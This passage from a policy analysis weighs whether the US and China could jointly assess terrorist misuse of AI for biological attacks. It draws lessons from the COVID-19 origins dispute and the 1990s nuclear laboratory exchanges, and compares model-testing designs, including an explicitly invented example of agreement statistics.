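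China has restricted information at home as well as abroad. In December 2020, the Associated Press reported on internal documents that required Chinese scientists to get approval from a government task force before publishing research on the virus's origin. A Chinese scientist in a joint project might therefore find something important and be unable to tell the American members.

Cooperation began to decline before the COVID-19 pandemic. China had already stopped sending bird flu samples, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its Beijing staff. The dispute over the virus's origin then gave both governments reasons not to rebuild that cooperation.

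### Distrust of what China discloses

American officials who proposed a joint assessment would have to explain why China would be more open than it was in 2021. Their answer would depend on the kind of evidence the assessment needed. Investigators studying the origin of COVID-19 needed specific samples and records from late 2019, and China held nearly all of them. If Chinese officials had destroyed a patient's sample, nobody could collect it again.

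Unlike the evidence in the COVID-19 dispute, much of the evidence on AI misuse is something other researchers can reproduce. If one country's team doubted the other's result from an open-weight model or a trial with novices, it could repeat the test without entering the other's laboratories.

Each government would still have to trust the other for some information, such as test results for closed American models and Chinese police records of attempts to make a weapon with AI. China also has reason to doubt what the United States shares, since American agencies have disclosed their assessments of the virus's origin slowly and in pieces. A joint team could state which estimates both sides had checked and which relied on one government's word, which the 2021 WHO-China team failed to do.

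### Beijing's fear of blame

Chinese leaders have good reason to expect that an inquiry could be used against them. After the CIA changed its position in January 2025, Senator Tom Cotton said in *Chairman Cotton Statement on CIA Findings on Covid Origins* (2025) that the most important thing now was to "make China pay". Two months later, a federal judge in Missouri ordered China to pay the state more than $24 billion, which showed Beijing how large the claims could become. The judgment concerned the hoarding of protective equipment, not the origin of the virus, and China did not defend itself in court.

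China has also punished others for raising the question of the virus's origin. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, Beijing restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. It gave trade reasons, though few in Australia believed them.

Blame should matter much less in an assessment of hypothetical attacks than in an inquiry into the origin of COVID-19. A scenario can describe a small group in an unnamed country using an unnamed AI model, so neither government has to answer for it. Fear of blame would return if the report named particular models, because a finding against Chinese models might lead to sanctions, just as a finding about a laboratory might lead to lawsuits.

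The dispute would return more strongly after a real attack. If an unfamiliar disease appeared in a Chinese city and American intelligence suspected that terrorists had used an AI model to cause it, investigators would first have to establish whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. They would need early samples, patient records and access to nearby laboratories, all of which China withheld after 2019. The review that Godek and Elmgren propose to hold after an AI incident could therefore fail after a biological incident even if it worked after a hacking incident.

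### Domestic politics

Joint work could call into question what each government has told its public about COVID-19. An American official who signed a report on biological risk with Chinese colleagues would have to defend it to politicians who think China covered up a leak. A Chinese official would have to avoid any wording that could seem like an admission about Wuhan.

Gabbard's release gives both sides another reason to be cautious about joint risk assessment. It included emails in which analysts asked ordinary questions and debated weak evidence, and she presented these emails as signs of a conspiracy. Experts who expect a later government to publish their drafts selectively may write less down or refuse to take part.

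Even so, the politics of COVID-19 did not stop the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel three months after Gabbard's accusations. One reason may be that their published statements left biology out, so the agreement doesn't show that talks on pathogens would have survived. Some of China's critics in Congress also support biosecurity measures. Cotton, who wanted to punish China over the pandemic, later co-sponsored the bill on mandatory DNA screening.

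| Obstacle | Effect on the origins inquiries | Likely effect on an assessment of terrorist misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of China's disclosure | Investigators could not get unique early evidence | Smaller for tests others can repeat; large for police data and unreleased models |
| Fear of blame | China limited the scope and refused a second phase | Small for imagined attackers; large if the report names models or follows a real attack |
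| Domestic politics | Both governments claimed more than the evidence allows | Serious for anything called a biology project; weaker for tests within the AI dialogue |

### Keeping laboratory accidents out of the estimate

The scope of a joint assessment could determine whether it has to count COVID-19. For example, if two teams estimated how often people cause pandemics by accident, using the 50 years from 1976 to 2025, both would count the 1977 influenza pandemic, which many scientists trace to a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A team that blames a laboratory for COVID-19 would count two such pandemics, or 4% a year, while a team that does not would count one, or 2% a year. The dispute over Wuhan alone would therefore double the estimate, although both figures are crude because they rest on very few events.

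The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 would not change an estimate of the risk of terrorist attacks, because neither the Chinese government nor any American agency thinks COVID-19 was a weapon. The two sides would have to word a mandate limited to such attacks carefully, because the Chinese term for biosecurity can also cover laboratory accidents. A mandate to assess "deliberate attacks by non-state actors using AI" would be safer than one that mentioned only biosecurity.

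That limit would exclude research accidents. AI models might also help well-meaning scientists do more risky experiments, and the resulting accidents could kill as many people as an attack. The two governments would have to study that danger separately or leave it until later.

They could also avoid the pressure for agreement that distorted the 2021 report. The National Intelligence Council's memo on the origin records in a single document which agencies favour each explanation and, in places, how confident they are. A US-China report could do the same, giving an American and a Chinese estimate for each input and a short explanation of any gap between them. This would be closer to a parallel assessment than a joint one, but readers could see where the two sides disagreed, and neither side would have to drop a line of inquiry to get the other to sign.

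## Whether models can be tested together without spreading dangerous knowledge

American and Chinese testers could compare their judgements of AI models without sharing any dangerous questions. The most practical way is to test the same open-weight models separately and then exchange verdicts. Closed models are much harder to test this way, because the developer has to provide access and may see the questions. In the 1990s, the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories ran a carefully controlled exchange, but a political scandal still ended it.

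### What a test can give away

A good test of biological misuse focuses on the steps where attackers are most likely to fail, so its questions and correct answers could help someone make a weapon. This makes them an information hazard, meaning true information that can do harm when it spreads. Publishing the questions also undermines the test, because developers may train a model on them, deliberately or not, and a high score then shows little about what the model can do.

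Publishing test results can also help attackers. If two governments published a list of the open-weight models they considered most dangerous, a terrorist would know which ones to download. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure, in which information is made public, shared only with trusted experts, or kept internal. Developers would share information with a wider group only when they were highly confident that it would not create an information hazard or an "attention hazard", such as pointing attackers towards an idea they had overlooked. American and Chinese officials would probably need the middle level, but they do not yet trust each other's experts.

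Even friendly governments have reasons to withhold some information from each other. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with partner institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

Closed models are also harder for outsiders to test. Outsiders can question a public version if the developer lets them, but the questions usually go to the developer's computers, so a Chinese team testing an American model could reveal its secret questions to an American company. The public version may also refuse to answer, which shows how well its safeguards work but not what the model knows. To find that out, testers need a version without the safeguards or access to the model's trained parameters, but this deeper access makes the model easier to steal.

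### Five possible designs

| Design | What each side reveals | What the result can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms and threat scenarios | Which attackers it worries about | That both are discussing the same risk |
| Exchange methods without questions | How it tests, including any gaps | That the other side knows how to test, but not that it does |
| Test the same open-weight models separately | Its verdicts, and some idea of its testers' skill | Whether the two countries' tests lead to the same verdicts |
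| Have a trusted third country run both sides' tests | Its questions, but only to the third country | How a model does on both sets of questions, if the operator is honest |
| Publish one statement on the level of risk | Little, if it relies on public evidence | That both governments accept the wording |

Agreeing on terms would be the easiest step. The glossary in INHR's proposals adapts WHO's definitions to AI. It extends biosecurity to preventing unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, and biosafety to preventing harm from a model's mistakes. The biosecurity definition suits closed models better than open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

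A threat scenario can describe attackers in detail without including information they could use. It might describe five people, one with a biology degree, who have a year, a rented laboratory and an open-weight model. Each country could write its own secret test questions for that scenario without naming a pathogen or a technique to the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks was the "low-hanging fruit" for the AI dialogue.

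Exchanging methods would go a step further, and Bessent has already said he expects it. Canada's AI safety institute describes what such an exchange might contain in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department, ISED. The institute advises testers to explain the purpose of a test, how they ran it, which version of the model they used and how uncertain the result is, but to withhold details that could enable misuse. An American tester could therefore tell a Chinese colleague how many questions a test contained, who checked the answers and how many attempts the model had, without revealing the questions.

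NTI and Concordia AI's working group of evaluators works this way. NTI (2026) covers both general-purpose and specialised biological models, but the group does not test individual models or certify anyone else's tests. Its members can improve each other's methods, but they cannot tell whether any developer uses those methods.

### Separate tests of the same open-weight model

Separate tests provide stronger evidence, because each side has to produce a result. Both teams would download the same version of a model, agree on a few settings and use their own secret questions. They would exchange verdicts at the same time, so neither could adjust its answer to match the other's. They could test both American and Chinese models to be fair to both industries.

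Allied institutes have found it hard to compare results even on simple tests. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the scores they recorded on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. By sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the three teams found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%.

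On a reading test, the same model scored 82.7 for the American team, which spent more time improving its instructions to the model, and 73.3 for the British team. If the threshold had been 80, only the American team would have found that the model exceeded it.

The method the three institutes used to reconcile their mathematics scores would be dangerous in biology, because the model's answers might contain information both governments want to keep from spreading. American and Chinese teams could instead start with harmless questions and share everything about that test until their scores matched. They would then record the settings and use the same ones for their secret biology questions. This would remove many accidental differences, although settings that work for mathematics might not draw out all the biological information a model can produce.

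They would also have to agree on who marks the answers. In a later exercise on AI agents, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23% to 28% of the time. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If an American team used an AI judge and a Chinese team used biologists, the two teams could give the same answer different marks.

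China does not belong to the network that ran these exercises. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

American participation has also been uneven. The United States helped lead the 2024 pilot, but it is not listed as a participant in the exercise on agents. It is also not listed for a February 2025 exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. None of the three exercises covered biology.

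China could use the network's methods without joining it. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI describes the network's first guidance for outside testers, which covers how to choose settings, score answers and keep records so that others can compare the results. American and Chinese teams could start from this guidance instead of negotiating each setting.

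### A worked example with invented verdicts

In this invented example, an American team and a Chinese team test the same ten open-weight models and rate each one above or below a threshold of concern. The American team rates six models above the threshold. The Chinese team rates four models above it, all among those six.

| | China rates above | China rates below |
|---|---|---|
| US rates above | 4 | 2 |
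| US rates below | 0 | 4 |

The teams agree on 8 of the 10 models, or 0.80. But they would agree on some models even if each had assigned its ratings at random. The chance that both would rate a given model above the threshold is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the chance that both would rate it below is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Together that makes 0.48. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, compares the two figures:

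kappa = (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here, 0.62 is the highest value possible, because one team rated 6 models above the threshold and the other rated 4, so they had to disagree on at least 2. The teams may therefore rank the models in much the same order and differ only in how high they set the threshold. If only 2 models had been above the threshold for both teams, they would have agreed on just 4 of the 10, and kappa would have been about −0.15. The teams would then have had to ask whether their tests measured the same thing.

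The two disputed models are the most useful part of the result. Suppose the American threshold is 55 out of 100 and the Chinese threshold is 60.

| Disputed model | American score | Chinese score | Likely reason for the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 58 | 58 | Different thresholds |
| Model F | 66 | 52 | Different questions or settings |

The teams already agree on what Model E can do, so more testing would not settle the dispute over it. Their governments would have to decide how cautious to be. Model F needs more testing, because the teams would still disagree if they used the same threshold. The Chinese team could repeat its test with the American settings. If its score rose to about 66, the settings would explain the gap. If it stayed near 52, the American questions might cover a skill that the Chinese questions miss, such as working out why an experiment failed. The American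 team could name that skill without revealing any of its questions.

Kappa means less with so few models. If the Chinese team had rated one fewer of its 4 models above the threshold, the figure would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.44. The governments would also do better to publish only the totals, because a terrorist could use the list of models rated above the threshold.

### A third country as operator

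If the dispute over Model F continued, a trusted third country could run both sets of questions. Its technicians would load the open-weight model onto a computer with no internet connection, run the American and Chinese tests, and give both governments the scores but not the questions. Each side could check the operator by mixing in harmless questions whose scores it already knew.

Singapore could run the tests. Its institute helped run the 2024 pilot and led the part of the agents exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which included tasks in Mandarin. But Beijing might not consider Singapore neutral, because it belongs to a network that includes the United States but not China. Any country that ran the tests would also hold two collections of dangerous questions, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

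This design solves less of the problem when the models are closed. The developer would have to either install a copy on the operator's computer, which increases the risk of theft, or let the operator send questions to the developer's machines, where the developer's staff might read them. The US government might also require a licence for the operator's staff, as it did for all foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026.

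### What happened to the nuclear laboratory exchanges

The closest precedent for sensitive technical work between the two countries is an exchange between their nuclear weapons laboratories. In July 1994, the State Department approved contacts between three American laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, writes that the exchange was at first limited to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials from six American agencies and departments supervised the exchange, and each country contributed equipment or expertise instead of money.

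The main project aimed to protect nuclear material from theft. The Chinese side provided a building at a civilian institute near Beijing, the nuclear material and measuring equipment. The Americans brought sensors, alarms and software to track the material. The two sides demonstrated the combined system to Chinese officials in the summer of 1998. Neither side had to discuss how its weapons worked. Similarly, AI testers can compare their test settings without sharing the test questions.

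Another failed proposal came from American scientists, who in 1996 suggested analysing the vibrations from mining explosions in both countries to help experts distinguish mining from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests refused, fearing that this seemingly harmless data would reveal how powerful those tests had been.

It had good reason to worry. *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, recounts that Americans who visited China's test site learned about its geology and the depth of its tunnels. The United States later used this information to estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. A series of biological test scores could likewise reveal more than either side intended, such as which skills each side's testers had learned to draw out of a model.

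The exchange ended in 1999 after a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of spying on American nuclear laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*, the committee alleged that China had acquired classified information on seven types of American thermonuclear weapons. American officials then discouraged contact with Chinese laboratories, and China broke off contact for several years.

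The espionage was at least partly real, but there is little evidence that the exchange was to blame. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory until 1997 and helped start the exchange, reviews the episode in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). A government panel found that China had obtained secret weapons information by spying, but it advised against abandoning scientific contacts. Evidence of the leak reached the CIA in 1995, a year before the exchange held its first workshops, so those workshops can't have been the source. But scientists from the two countries had been visiting each other since the 1970s, and the timing doesn't rule out those earlier visits as the source.

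Hecker has an obvious interest in defending the programme, but a paper from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, also rejects the suggestion that the contacts were uncontrolled and describes "elaborate controls" from the beginning. Although these controls may have protected the secrets, they did not keep the exchange going.

Restarting the programme was harder than starting it. In the early 2000s, the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research wanted a letter from the US Energy Department stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Hecker recounts that Linton Brooks, the American official responsible, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". The weapons laboratories never resumed the programme. A joint AI testing project would be easier to defend if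 both governments recorded each year what they had gained from it, while the officials who had approved it were still in office.

Work on terrorism did recover, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics American laboratories and Chinese civilian agencies improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. They faced a common threat and a fixed deadline, and the work did not involve either country's weapons. This is a better precedent for the AI dialogue than the weapons laboratories' exchange, although guarding radioactive material reveals much less than testing an advanced model.

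### One statement on the level of risk

A joint statement could avoid secret questions by relying on published evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews such evidence, but China took part and the United States did not. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists China, but not the United States, among the countries represented on the report's advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, confirmed that Washington had declined to back it. Both governments had taken part in the interim version in 2024, so this form of cooperation has declined.

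China's place on the panel also committed Beijing to very little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) states that the panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy. The independent experts who wrote the report had full control over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). This helped keep governments from bargaining over the findings, but it also means nobody can cite the report as China's official estimate of biological risk.

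The United Nations offers another route. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report in 2026, in time for a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). However, the United States seems unlikely to sign because Trump opposes global regulation.

A statement by the two governments alone would need careful wording. If they called the risk "moderate", one might mean a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack each year and the other 1 in 50. They could prevent this confusion by giving a numerical range for each word and naming the scenario, the period and the kinds of model they had considered. Without those details, agreeing on a word would not show that they agreed on the risk.

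### Who would do the work, and what they may share

In the United States, CAISI is the obvious choice to run separate tests, given its work on GLM-5.2. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most detailed published biology tests. Tianjin University's biosafety centre could supply knowledge of pathogens that a computer laboratory may lack.

CAISI is a government agency, while the Chinese institutions are research bodies. When Hecker was preparing to visit China's weapons laboratory in 1994, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia told him to come either as a scientist and deal with the laboratory directly, or as an official and deal with the government, with "no mixing." If this still holds, a visit from CAISI might need approval from a Chinese ministry, whereas an American university or non-profit could approach the Shanghai laboratory directly. Scientists could then work out the method, and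 officials could exchange the verdicts.

Both countries would also need a rule against creating anything dangerous to check whether a model's answer was right. INHR recommends using safe stand-in experiments and avoiding laboratory checks that could produce a dangerous organism or molecule. Both governments should accept that this would leave some doubt about the most alarming answers.

The information each side may lawfully share depends on how the joint test is designed. Published methods raise the fewest problems, since American export rules generally exempt information already public. Secret test questions are legally riskier, because the same rules cover technology for producing certain pathogens. China has laws on state secrets and requires a security review before organisations send "important data" abroad, so a Chinese laboratory might need permission even to share detailed scores.

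Treaties could also obstruct joint testing. In the early 1980s, Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Hecker, US officials refused because they thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. A cautious lawyer could object to sharing biological test questions on similar grounds, because the BWC forbids its members to help other countries acquire biological weapons. Exchanging verdicts on models that anyone can download would be much easier to defend.

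Before testing begins, each government could settle most of these doubts by approving a short list of what its testers may disclose. The list might include the model's name and version, the settings, the number of questions, the general skill tested and the final verdict. It would exclude the questions, the model's answers and any method of bypassing its safeguards. The two sides could try the list on one older open-weight model before using it on a new one.
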